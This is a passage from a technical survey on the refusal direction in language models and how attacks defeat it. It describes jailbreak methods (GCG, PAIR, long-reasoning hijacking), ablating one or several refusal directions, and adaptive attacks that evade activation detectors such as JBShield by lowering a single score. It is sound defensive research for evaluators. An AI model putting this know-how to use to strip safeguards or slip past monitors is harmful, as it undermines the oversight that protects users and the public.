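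Lowering the feature also does not guarantee a harmful answer, so measuring the feature cannot replace measuring attack success. Across five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and no added defence, PAP succeeded on 2.2% to 7.5% of requests, compared with 17.5% to 59.5% for GCG. AutoDAN succeeded on 89.5% of requests to Gemma-2 2B but none of those to Llama-3 8B.

Attacks can also differ in what they suppress. Coalson and Hong retrained Llama-3 8B to refuse through several directions, five of which were clearly active on harmful prompts. GCG lowered the activation of each by only 10–15%. AutoDAN and PAIR lowered the first two by 53–58% and the other three by 25–45%. An evaluator who tried only GCG would have greatly underestimated how far a prompt can suppress the first two directions.

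Some attacks may also exploit weaknesses that the estimated direction misses. After Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B to refuse with the feature ablated, some GCG prompts still worked. Many of these led the model to answer in another language or in slang, which differs from the style of the Alpaca instructions the researchers had used to estimate the direction. A test should therefore include requests in several languages and styles, even if the estimate came from standard English.

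### Whether the harmfulness signal survives

Yu and colleagues interpret their results to mean that attacks make harmful requests look harmless to the model. Zhao and colleagues dispute this as a general explanation, because activations at the end of the chat template group by whether the model refuses. A jailbreak prompt may resemble a harmless one there only because the model is about to answer both. They therefore looked for the harmfulness signal at the last token of the user's text.

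They gave each prompt a harmfulness score, calculated at every layer and then averaged:

harmfulness score = (similarity to the average harmful instruction) − (similarity to the average harmless instruction)

A positive score means that the activation is closer to those of harmful instructions. A refusal score was calculated in the same way at the end of the template, using refused and accepted instructions for comparison.

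For adversarial suffixes and jailbreak templates, the refusal score was generally negative, but in some cases the harmfulness score stayed high, meaning the model still represented the request as harmful but answered it anyway. Some persuasive prompts made the harmfulness score negative too. The result for suffixes fits earlier work by Zou and colleagues, cited by Arditi and colleagues, which found that suffixes do not significantly alter a model's representation of harmfulness.

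The sign of the harmfulness score roughly indicates how often the harmfulness signal survives. Among prompts that had jailbroken one of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the score was positive for 91–100% of those with suffixes. For persuasive prompts, the share was 41.6% in Llama-2, 65% in Llama-3 and 75% in Qwen2. For templates, it was 100% in the two Llama models but only 53.5% in Qwen2. Knowing the type of attack is therefore not enough to predict which signal it will affect, so a defender has to measure both signals in the model concerned.

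If an attack suppresses refusal but leaves the harmfulness signal intact, a defender can use that signal in a detector or train the model to tie refusal more closely to it. A detector that reads only the refusal direction will probably fail when the model's refusal does.

If the harmfulness signal changes as well, neither signal is reliable. A separate model that reads the prompt may not help much either. Llama Guard 3, a newer version of the safety classifier in the ablation experiments, flagged between 0% and 17.8% of the persuasive prompts that had succeeded. Checking the reply seems more promising, because a harmful answer has to contain the harmful content, however innocent the request sounded. It also helps to check by hand that a persuasive rewrite still asks for the same thing, because a low harmfulness score is correct if the rewrite has made the request harmless.

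### How a one-letter answer format suppresses refusal

Prompts can suppress the feature even when nobody intends an attack. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They gave the models the original questions with an instruction to reply only with the letter of the correct answer. They also tested the questions without the answer options, reworded where necessary, and let the models answer freely.

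The models almost never refused questions in multiple-choice form, even those that Llama-3.1 8B refused in most of ten attempts when it could answer freely. Llama answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones it never refused. It therefore had the knowledge to answer both sets, and the multiple-choice format stopped it from refusing.

The activations of Llama-3.1 8B changed in the same way. The difference was clearest at layer 11, where the average cosine similarities with the refusal direction were as follows:

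| Prompt | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Often-refused questions, free answer | 0.11–0.12 |
| The same questions, one-letter answer | 0.035–0.038 |
| Harmless comparison prompts | about 0.03 |
| Clearly harmful comparison prompts | about 0.34 |

The one-letter format cut the similarity to roughly a third, almost to the level of harmless prompts. The effect was much weaker in Qwen3 8B, and the measurement there is based on few questions because that model seldom refused.

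To find the cause, Epifantsev and colleagues varied the instructions that came with the questions. They measured the probability that the reply would begin with "I", which begins 99.5% of Llama's refusals but only 1.7% of its other answers. On 154 questions, an instruction to give only a letter reduced this probability from about 0.5 to about 0.05. Merely introducing the question as multiple choice left it between 0.34 and 0.52. The result was the same whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message, so the trigger is the demand for a single letter. Part of the drop is expected because a model that follows the instruction has to start with a letter from A to D. The lower similarity with the refusal direction is better evidence that the format affects the feature itself.

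The researchers think that choosing a letter competes with refusing. In Llama-3.1 8B, the probability of the correct letter rises sharply between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of a refusal in a free answer rises gradually from about layer 11. They tested this by switching off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters, which lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised the probability of a refusal from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. These results support the competition explanation, but most of the lost refusal did not come back. In Qwen3 8B, refusal did not return at all, so the causal evidence comes from a single small model.

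A single letter usually gives an attacker less than a full answer would, so the lack of refusals on WMDP is not a serious leak in itself. The greater problem is for evaluation, because a multiple-choice score measures whether a model can retrieve hazardous knowledge and gives little evidence of whether it would refuse to explain it. Evaluators should ask the same questions in open form and also test harmful requests under other strict output formats, which might also reduce refusals. Epifantsev and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues, who found that forcing 14 models to choose between harmful options led to more policy violations. Chen and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their result does not show whether the refusal feature was responsible.

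### What long reasoning does to the feature

In a reasoning model, a prompt can also affect refusal through the chain of thought it produces. Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, and five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain varied much less than answers to the same prompt overall. For GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was almost fixed once the chain was complete.

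On prompts where the outcome depended most on the chain of thought, its first sentence often decided whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average StrongREJECT scores of 0.00 and 0.98 over 15 runs each. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually. A user who can influence how a model begins to reason may therefore influence whether it refuses.

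In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured the refusal feature during long reasoning. (This is a different team from the one that separated harmfulness from refusal.) They first checked that the refusal direction had its usual effect in Qwen3-14B by showing that ablating it raised attack success from 11% to 91%. They then put the same harmless puzzle before harmful, disguised harmful and harmless requests, and cut off the model's reasoning about the puzzle at six lengths between 1,000 and 47,000 tokens.

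As the reasoning grew longer, the refusal feature weakened for both kinds of harmful request, especially in the late layers, but hardly changed for harmless requests. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern. The researchers attribute this to dilution, in which the harmful request receives a smaller share of the model's attention as harmless text accumulates. This resembles the effect of the suffix in Qwen 1.8B, except that here the model writes most of the competing text.

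A pilot experiment had suggested that reasoning length affects behaviour too. The reasoning model s1-32B complied with 27% of 100 harmful instructions when the researchers cut its reasoning short, 51% with its normal reasoning and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer. The last condition changed the prompt's wording as well as the reasoning length, so the pilot cannot separate their effects. The measurements in Qwen3-14B are more convincing evidence about length because the puzzle prompt stayed the same.

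More reasoning does not always weaken refusal. Yang and colleagues found that a model's original chain of thought helped it keep refusing while they steered its activations towards compliance. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on what the model reasons about. Thinking about why a request is harmful could support refusal, while thousands of tokens about a puzzle could draw attention away from the request. A developer should therefore measure the feature at the end of both the prompt and the reasoning, and include cases where most of the reasoning is about something other than the request.

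### Evidence from larger and closed models

All the measurements of activations under these prompts come from open models with at most 20 billion parameters. The suffix study used a model with 1.8 billion, and the restoration, harmfulness and one-letter experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion. Ablation has worked on models with up to 72 billion parameters, which shows that the feature controls refusal in larger models too, but prompts may not lower it as much in those models.

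The evidence for the largest models is only about behaviour. Zhao, Fu and colleagues tested 100 HarmBench requests using prompts that cause long, harmless reasoning. The attack succeeded on 99% of the requests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% with o4-mini, 100% with Grok 3 Mini and 94% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Three earlier attacks on reasoning models had reached only 5% to 22% on Claude 4 Sonnet. The attack revises its prompts in response to the target's replies, so these rates measure success over repeated attempts. The models date from 2025, and the results may not apply to their successors.

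The researchers also tried GPT-5-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The attack succeeded on 72% of 50 requests at the minimal level, 76% at the low level and 68% at the high level. The highest and lowest rates differ by only four requests, so there is little sign that a higher setting protects the model.

These results show that prompts can defeat refusals in large closed models, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do so by lowering the refusal feature. The developer has the weights, so it can test this by collecting jailbreaks that work on its model, measuring the refusal and harmfulness signals for each, and running the prompts again with the refusal feature restored. If a jailbreak still works, it does not depend on lowering that feature, and a defence that only strengthens the feature is unlikely to stop it.

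## Checking whether the model has a second way to refuse

Attackers with the weights can remove the refusal direction completely, and attackers who can only send prompts can weaken it. The remaining protection depends on whether anything else in the model still produces refusals. Since 2024, researchers have found many more directions connected with refusal, but an extra direction helps only if it can still cause a refusal after the first is removed. In most models tested so far, it apparently cannot.

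### Directions for different kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. Joad and colleagues estimated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crime, give professional advice, answer questions with missing information, and answer questions that treat the model as a person. They compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is u · v for two directions u and v of length 1. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.6, or an angle of about 53° between them.

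In Gemma-2 9B, similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 were typical, and a few pairs were close to 0, or almost at right angles. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a similarity within a few hundredths of 0, so 0.5 is a large overlap. But if u and v have a similarity of 0.5, ablating u still leaves a signal along v with √(1 − 0.5²), or about 87%, of its original length.

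Ablating the direction for safety refusals made those refusals collapse, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as if they were people. A model that still refuses some requests after ablation therefore may not have a second way to refuse harmful ones, so an evaluator should count refusals of harmful requests separately from other refusals.

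Joad and colleagues also tried each of the 11 directions on a common pool of requests that the models had refused. Most had little effect. The best one reversed 14.1% of the refusals in Gemma-2 9B, 39.1% in Llama-3 8B and 73.5% in Qwen 7B. A direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 81.1%, 69.5% and 87.1% in the same three models. The mixture gives only one direction, so the different kinds of refusal must share a large component. An evaluator who had tried only the 11 separate directions might have concluded that Gemma-2 9B resists ablation.

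The directions differ partly in the wording they produce. Adding the direction for questions that treat the model as a person made the models stress that they were not human, while adding the direction for incomplete requests made them briefly express confusion. Joad and colleagues examined this with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found a small set of features shared across the kinds of refusal and a larger set tied to particular styles or subjects.

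Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to reveal the system prompt in Gemma-2 9B. The directions that separated these two kinds of prompt from ordinary questions had a cosine similarity of only 0.252. When they added the difference in means for harmful requests to the model's activations on questions about the system prompt, the frequency of expressions such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. The model still refused more than 80% of the questions, but gave safety as the reason.

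They also switched off the 250 autoencoder features most associated with each kind of prompt at one middle layer. A judge model then classified each reply as a refusal, a deflection or neither. For questions about the system prompt, refusals fell from 65% to 40% and deflections rose from 35% to 50%. For harmful requests, refusals fell from 100% to 70%, with 5% deflections and 25% neither. The same edit at a later layer gave 75% refusals, 15% deflections and 10% neither.

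With 20 prompts of each kind, 5% is one reply. The edit also changed only one layer at a time, so the remaining refusals are weak evidence about what would survive ablation at every layer. But the three categories are worth copying. A deflection withholds the harmful content without openly refusing, so counting only refusals would misclassify it as a successful attack.

### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for several directions that all control the refusal of harmful requests. They adjusted a vector step by step, rather than averaging activations, so that ablating it would make the model answer harmful requests but barely change its answers to harmless ones, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests.

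The third goal made the direction more precise. Llama-3 8B scored 52.8% on TruthfulQA with no ablation, 48.7% with the difference-in-means direction ablated, and 51.0% with the optimised direction ablated. An imprecise estimate of the feature may therefore have caused some of the loss in truthfulness that Arditi and colleagues found.

The researchers then extended the search from one direction to a concept cone, a region in which every direction controls the same concept. A cone built from n directions b₁ to bₙ, all at right angles to each other, contains every vector of the form

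r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where no λ is negative and at least one is above zero. If b₁ is (1, 0) and b₂ is (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8), which would need a negative amount of b₁. The definition excludes negative amounts because subtracting one refusal direction could cancel the effect of another.

Wollschläger and colleagues tested the cones by sampling 256 directions from each and ablating them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Ineffective directions became more common as the number of dimensions grew, though less quickly in the larger Qwen models.

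An effective direction in the cone is one that disables refusal when an attacker removes it alone. A five-dimensional cone therefore does not provide five layers of protection, and a larger cone gives the attacker more directions to choose from.

### Why directions at right angles can depend on each other

If two directions are at right angles, ablating one does not immediately change the component along the other. For example, ablating (1, 0) from the activation (4, 3) leaves (0, 3). But later layers compute new values from what remains. Suppose a later layer adds twice the first component to the second. The second component would rise to 3 + 2 × 4 = 11 in the original model but stay at 3 in the ablated one. An attacker who ablated only the first direction would therefore also have removed most of the second signal.

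Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of dependence in practice. They searched for a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means and tracked both directions through the model's layers on 128 harmful instructions. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer examined. When they added this criterion to their search, they still found several directions that reduced refusals much more than random ones did, although each new direction tended to be less effective than the last.

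When these directions were ablated together in Gemma-2 2B, each additional direction raised the attack success rate, and ablating four or more outperformed ablating the difference in means. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no improvement, which suggests that those were versions of the same signal. The independent directions seem to capture different parts of refusal, but the researchers optimised all of them towards the same target answers, so they may be less distinct than the criterion implies.

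Prompts can affect these other directions too. The researchers used GCG to find suffixes that suppressed the first independent direction, and these jailbroke the model 36% of the time. A defender therefore can't assume that a second direction is safe from attackers who have no access to the activations.

### Removing several directions at once

In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) tested how much more an attacker gains from ablating several directions than one. They estimated 16 directions from different groups of harmful prompts, then used separate validation prompts to choose combinations of two to seven. Unlike the independent directions above, many of these 16 were closely aligned. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on 159 HarmBench requests for five of their models, with the default system prompts.

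| Model | One direction | Two directions | Best result with two to seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 7.5 | 59.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 15.1 | 82.4 | 88.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 38.9 | 93.1 | 96.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8 | 75.5 | 91.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.0 | 89.3 | 96.0 |

Piras and colleagues' single direction was probably a poor estimate for Llama-3 8B and Llama-2 7B. Coalson and Hong reached 92.0% on Llama-3 8B and 66.5% on Llama-2 7B by ablating a single difference-in-means direction, while Piras and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce even the 22.6% that Arditi and colleagues had reported for Llama-2 7B with its system prompt. The first column is therefore weak evidence that Llama-3 8B has a second way to refuse that fails only when the attacker removes another direction. Piras and colleagues also ran a separate search for each number of directions, with 128 trials for two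 or three and 512 for four or more. Part of the gain may come from this search, which used over 2,000 trials per model.

The evidence about larger models conflicts in the same way. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, edited Qwen3 reasoning models of four sizes. Removing the difference-in-means direction gave attack success rates of 80% at 1.7 billion parameters and 51% at 4 billion, but only 7% at 8 billion and 6% at 14 billion. Removing five directions, found by a different method, raised the rates for the two largest models to 73% and 19%. Winninger concludes that refusal in larger reasoning models occupies several dimensions, so removing one is not enough.

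However, Zhao, Fu and colleagues had raised attack success on Qwen3-14B from 11% to 91% by ablating one direction, and Yamaguchi and colleagues had cut refusals in Qwen3-8B from 60.0% to 8.5%. The choice of prompts may explain the difference. Winninger used closely matched pairs, such as hacking a government database and securing one, which may give a different vector than a comparison with everyday instructions. Whatever the cause, if ablating one estimated direction fails to stop refusals, that is weak evidence that the model has a second way to refuse.

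### Why present refusal mechanisms fail open

Coalson and Hong describe the problem in terms from safety engineering. A refusal mechanism fails open if partial failure leads to compliance, and fails closed if it leads to refusal. An electric door lock, for example, fails open if a power cut unlocks it.

They accept that models have several refusal features, but argue that these do not act as backups. Their main evidence is that ablating the difference in means raised attack success on 200 harmful requests from 1.0% to 66.5% in Llama-2 7B, from 2.5% to 92.0% in Llama-3 8B, from 2.0% to 91.0% in Gemma-2 2B and from 1.5% to 60.0% in Gemma-2 9B. If another feature could have produced refusals in its place, these rates should have stayed low.

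Two toy circuits show how a model can have two refusal signals and still comply with harmful requests when it loses one of them. Suppose signals a and b are each 1 on a clearly harmful request and 0 on an ordinary harmless one. One circuit refuses if a + b is at least 1.5, so it normally needs both signals. The other refuses if a + b is at least 0.5, so either signal is enough.

| Situation | a | b | Circuit that needs both | Circuit that needs either |
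|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 1 | 1 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmful request, a removed | 0 | 1 | Answers | Refuses |
| Harmful request, both signals halved by a prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 | Answers | Refuses |
| Harmful request, both removed | 0 | 0 | Answers | Answers |
| Harmless request, a raised by 2 | 2 | 0 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmless request that looks risky | 0.6 | 0 | Answers | Refuses |

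Both circuits have the same two signals and behave identically on a normal harmful request, so measuring activations would not distinguish them. Adding a signal may not either, because adding enough of it makes both circuits refuse. An evaluator can tell them apart only by removing or weakening a signal. The last row shows a possible drawback of redundancy, which is that a circuit that refuses on either signal can also decline more harmless requests.

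Coalson and Hong saw a similar contrast in two versions of Llama-3 8B that they had trained to refuse under ablation. In one version, several of the ten identified directions could make the model refuse harmless requests when added alone, but attack success still rose steadily from 0% to 97% as they removed more of the directions together. They had trained the other version with all the earlier directions blocked at each stage, and attack success reached only 1% with all ten removed. Evidence that a direction can cause refusal is therefore not enough to show that it can serve as a backup.

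The diagnosis fits the four undefended models well, but all of them have at most 9 billion parameters and none is a reasoning model. Even after ablation, Llama-2 7B gave no harmful answer to about a third of the harmful requests, and Gemma-2 9B gave none to 40%. The replies to those requests may include refusals from another mechanism, deflections, or failed attempts to answer, and the overall rates don't distinguish between them.

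### How the wording of refusals may concentrate the feature

Refusals in training data often open with the same few words. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studied whether this repetition makes refusal easier to remove from OLMo-2 1B, a small open model.

The proposed mechanism depends on the first token of the refusal. The model has an output vector for every token, and training it to begin with a particular token pushes its final activation towards that token's vector. If every refusal begins with "I", training pushes the activations for different harmful prompts in largely the same direction. Varied openings should spread these pushes over more directions.

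Labunets measures this spread by stable rank. For a set of activation changes, it is

stable rank = (sum of their squared lengths) ÷ (largest sum of their squared components along any one direction)

The stable rank is 1 if all the changes lie along a single line. For the opening tokens, the formula reduces to the number of refusals divided by the number that share the most common opening. If 80 refusals all begin with "I", the stable rank is 80 ÷ 80 = 1. If they have 16 different openings that each occur five times, it is 80 ÷ 5 = 16.

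The stable rank of OLMo's activations, measured relative to the average for harmless prompts, was only about 1 to 3 on several sets of 60 prompts. Labunets then compared sets of 80 harmful prompts, where the refusals in the dataset for each set had between 1 and 16 different openings. Sets with more openings had a higher stable rank, and ablation had a weaker effect on them, although refusals changed only slightly. But the sets contained different prompts, so the subject of the requests might explain part of the result.

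Labunets avoided this problem by keeping the prompts fixed while fine-tuning copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings used about equally often. Labunets then compared the first saved version of each copy that refused at least 60% of the questions. Ablation removed fewer refusals from the copies trained on more varied openings.

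This case study used one model with about a billion parameters and a tiny fine-tuning set. Labunets also tested only the ablation of a single vector and considers varied wording unlikely to be a complete defence. Even if refusal is spread over several directions, the mechanism might still need most of them, as the first toy circuit does. Varying the openings takes little enough effort to be worth trying, but a developer would still have to test whether refusal survives the removal of more than one direction.

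### Estimating the feature again after removing it

Coalson and Hong's training method repeatedly finds a refusal direction, removes it and trains the model to refuse without it. An evaluator can use the same cycle without the training to look for a second way to refuse:

1. Ablate the refusal direction and measure refusals, deflections and harmful answers on harmful requests.
2. If many refusals remain, run the ablated model on harmful and harmless prompts and estimate a refusal direction from its new activations.
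3. Ablate both directions together and measure the replies again. Repeat the cycle while refusals remain and the model still works normally.

If the new estimate is a difference in means, it will be at right angles to the old direction. Every ablated activation has no component along the old direction, so neither do the two means or the difference between them.

Directions from other methods may overlap, in which case ablating them one after the other can bring back part of the first signal. For example, with the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation (2, 3, 1), removing the first direction gives (0, 3, 1). Then removing the second gives (−1.44, 1.08, 1), which again has a component along the first. The evaluator can avoid this by replacing the second direction with the part of it at right angles to the first, scaled to length 1, which is (0, 1, 0). Removing both then leaves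 (0, 0, 1).

If the model stops refusing harmful requests after the first ablation, it has no working backup. If it still refuses many of them, the evaluator should try other ways of estimating a single direction before concluding that the model has a backup. Piras and colleagues' result for Llama-3 8B would have looked like evidence of a backup, but ablating a better estimate of the direction removed most of the model's protection. The difference in means is not always the better estimate. On a version of Llama-3 8B that Coalson and Hong had retrained, ablating the difference in means gave an attack success rate of 0%, while ablating an optimised direction gave 17%.

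If a model still refuses after any one direction is removed but stops refusing when two are removed, it has a real backup. This could protect it from a prompt that suppresses only one of them, but an attacker with the weights can remove both. If refusal persists after several rounds of removal, the model may rely on something that a direction cannot capture, or the directions may be poorly estimated. Coalson and Hong found a case like this in their retrained Llama-3 8B, where the last five of the ten directions were barely active on any prompts. They suspect the model had learned a non-linear mechanism.

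The test also needs a control, because removing more directions does more damage to the model, and the damage alone may stop it from refusing. Winninger removed random directions for comparison. Removing up to ten did not change the refusal rates of the two larger Qwen3 models, but in the smallest model random removal raised attack success from 22% to 45%.

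## Judging a detector that reads the same feature

Most models that researchers have tested stop refusing harmful requests once an attack removes or weakens the refusal feature, so developers often add a detector as a second defence. But if the detector is an activation probe that flags prompts on which the refusal feature is strong, an attack that weakens the feature can get past both the model and the probe.

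### How a detector inherits its signal's weaknesses

Suppose a model refuses when the component along the refusal direction is above 4, and a detector flags the prompt when the same component is above 3. A harmful request with a component of 5 triggers both. If an attack lowers the component to 3.5, the model answers but the detector still flags the prompt. If the attack lowers it to 2, the model answers and the detector doesn't flag the prompt. With the detector in place, the attacker has to lower the component further, but doesn't need a new kind of attack.

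When a detector is in place, an attacker generally needs a prompt that both produces a harmful answer and keeps the detector's score below its threshold. Attackers who already search for prompts automatically can add the second condition to their search, so anyone who can change the feature the detector reads can also change its decision. The detector also has other weaknesses, such as false alarms and gaps in its training data.

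This argument is strongest when refusal and the detector respond to the same signal, or to signals that move together. The attacker also has to know enough about the detector to test prompts on a copy of it, or be able to infer from the service's behaviour whether it flagged a prompt. The attacker must also be free to vary the input over many attempts. Someone who can add any text to a prompt can try far more variations than someone who can only fill in a short form.

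The argument is weaker if whatever suppresses refusal also makes the prompt look unusual. A secret key can stop the attacker from building an accurate copy of the detector. A separate model has its own activations, so lowering a signal in the chat model does not automatically lower a signal in the separate one. Checking the reply also helps, because a harmful answer has to contain the harmful content in some form. None of these makes evasion impossible.

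Image recognition researchers met this problem years earlier, when several groups proposed detectors for adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten detectors they examined, using attacks that took the detector into account. Bailey and colleagues, cited in *Revisiting JBShield*, showed that attacks on language models can bypass leading activation detectors by making harmful prompts produce harmless-looking activations.

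### Counting the attacks that get past both barriers

A detector's overall miss rate does not show how much protection it adds. Suppose refusal fails on 10% of attacks and the detector misses 5%. The table shows what could happen to 1,000 attacks.

| Outcome | Failures are independent | Every miss falls where refusal fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers, detector misses | 5 | 50 |
| Model answers, detector flags | 95 | 50 |
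| Model refuses, detector misses | 45 | 0 |
| Model refuses, detector flags | 855 | 900 |

If the failures are independent, 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, so 0.5% of attacks get past both barriers. If every miss falls on an attack that the model answers, the figure is 5%, ten times as high. The detector catches 95% of all attacks in both cases, so that number cannot tell them apart. The calculation that works in every case is

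share past both = share past refusal × detector's miss rate on the attacks that got past refusal

The last factor is 5% in the independent case and 50% in the other. An evaluator should therefore measure the miss rate on successful jailbreaks alone. Including attacks that the model refuses anyway can make a detector look much more useful than it is.

This calculation applies to a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who designs new prompts against the combined system can raise both failure rates, so the attacker's success rate could exceed 5%.

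### JBShield and the weakness of requiring two alarms

JBShield computes two scores from a prompt's activations at the last token. For the toxic score, it takes the difference between the prompt and the average harmless prompt, then measures how closely this matches the typical difference between harmful and harmless prompts. For the jailbreak score, it takes the difference between the prompt and the average plain harmful request, then measures how closely this matches the typical effect of a jailbreak. JBShield flags the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds.

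Suppose both thresholds are 0.5. A plain harmful request with a toxic score of 0.8 and a jailbreak score of 0.2 passes the detector, presumably because the model should refuse it anyway. The detector flags a jailbreak with scores of 0.8 and 0.7. But if an attacker lowers the toxic score to 0.4, the jailbreak passes even though its jailbreak score is still 0.7. Requiring both scores to exceed their thresholds can reduce false positives, but it also lets an attacker evade the detector by lowering only one of them.

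JBShield's developers reported a 0% success rate for an adaptive version of GCG against Llama-3 8B. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, May 2026) notes that they had not described this attack in detail or released an implementation. Derya and Sunar therefore designed their own adaptive attack. They assumed an attacker with full access to the model and the detector. They counted an attack as successful only if the detector did not flag it and the judge from the SORRY-Bench benchmark rated the answer unsafe.

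Prompts that only had to suppress refusal succeeded in at most 6.1% of cases. The jailbreak score flagged all of these prompts, and the toxic score flagged at least 92.8%. JBShield's signals therefore did not simply fall with refusal, which fits the evidence that a model can still represent a request as harmful while answering it. Reading a signal other than refusal protected the model from attackers who ignored the detector.

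JBShield did not protect the model from attackers who took it into account. Prompts designed to both suppress refusal and evade JBShield had an average success rate of 46.2% across five settings, with a high of 53.4%. The toxic score flagged almost none of these prompts. The jailbreak score flagged all of them, but JBShield only treats a prompt as a jailbreak when both scores flag it.

If JBShield had flagged prompts on either score, it would have caught all of them. But the attacker could then have tried to lower both scores, and the looser rule might have flagged more harmless prompts. In other tests, Derya and Sunar found it easy to lower the jailbreak score alone, but those prompts produced no harmful answers. Across their prompts, lowering one score tended to raise the other. Flagging on either score would probably have made JBShield harder to beat, but nobody can tell how much harder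 without designing an attack against that rule.

The success rates exclude requests for which the search produced no candidate prompt. In the best setting, it produced candidates for 88 of 100 requests, so the 53.4% success rate means 47 successes. A simpler attack that only had to evade the detector produced 94 candidates, and half of them succeeded, which is also 47. Explicitly suppressing refusal therefore did not increase the number of successes, at least in those two runs.

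Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples did not fix the weakness. Attack success ranged from 43.6% to 64.1% and did not fall steadily with more examples. A second version, which steers the model's activations instead of only flagging the prompt, reduced attack success in the best main setting from 53.4% to 30.7%. This version responds to each score separately, which may explain why it still helped when the toxic score was low. All these results come from one model, Llama-3 8B.

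### Comparing refusal signals across layers

Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures 15 alignments between a prompt and the refusal direction across three layers, then checks whether they resemble those of ordinary requests, either harmless or harmful. It needs no examples of jailbreaks.

RTV measures resemblance by Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each number usually varies and which numbers vary together:

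distance = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the list of 15 numbers for a prompt, μ is the average list for one group of ordinary prompts, and Σ is the group's covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary within the group. If the list had only one number, the formula would give its distance from the average in standard deviations. For example, if the average alignment is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.02, an alignment of 0.04 is 3 standard deviations from the average.

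With two numbers, the distance also depends on how they combine. Suppose two alignments normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. A prompt on which both are one standard deviation above average has a distance of about 1.05. If one is a standard deviation above and the other a standard deviation below, the distance is about 3.16, even though each value on its own is as common as in the first case. An attack that changes the alignment at one layer but not at another can therefore stand out.

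RTV scores each prompt by its distance to the harmless group or the harmful group, whichever is closer. The median score was 2.7 for both kinds of ordinary prompt and 7.1 for the prompts Derya and Sunar designed to beat JBShield. RTV separated these prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.99.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. If three attacks score 7, 5 and 3, and two ordinary prompts score 4 and 2, the attack scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

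This number does not measure how well the detector performs at the threshold an operator would use. RTV caught all 164 attacks when it flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, but only 133 (81.1%) when it flagged 1%. Even a 1% false-positive rate could be too high for a large service, because it would mean 10,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts.

More importantly, those 164 prompts were not aimed at RTV. Derya and Sunar therefore gave an attacker full knowledge of RTV, including its threshold and calibration data. The stronger of their two adaptive attacks succeeded on 7% of requests and took an average of 514.5 search steps, 13 times the 39.6 taken by the attack on JBShield. Because it also succeeded less often, it took roughly 7,350 steps per success, compared with 74 for the attack on JBShield.

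They attribute this resistance to a conflict between the attacker's aims. The prompt has to move the activations away from refusal to get an answer, but it also has to keep the alignments typical of harmless prompts to avoid a flag. This explanation seems incomplete, because models don't refuse most harmless prompts. A prompt that produced exactly the same activations as those harmless prompts should meet both conditions. The suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied had already brought one measure of the refusal feature close to its level on harmless prompts.

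In the measurements, the attack on JBShield had moved the activations at a middle layer to a point between the harmful and harmless averages, but by the last layer the model's own processing had moved them back towards the harmful average. An attacker may therefore be able to control the signal at one layer without controlling the whole pattern. If so, RTV's protection depends on how well attackers can learn to control several layers together, which is less reassuring than a conflict they can't avoid.

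The tests provide some evidence that more computing alone would not be enough for the attacks to succeed. Most searches used all 600 steps allowed, while successful ones took 181 on average, so the successes were mostly on easy requests. But each test used only 100 requests, and the defence's designers chose the attacks. They also did not test an attacker who can change the numerical inputs directly instead of choosing words.

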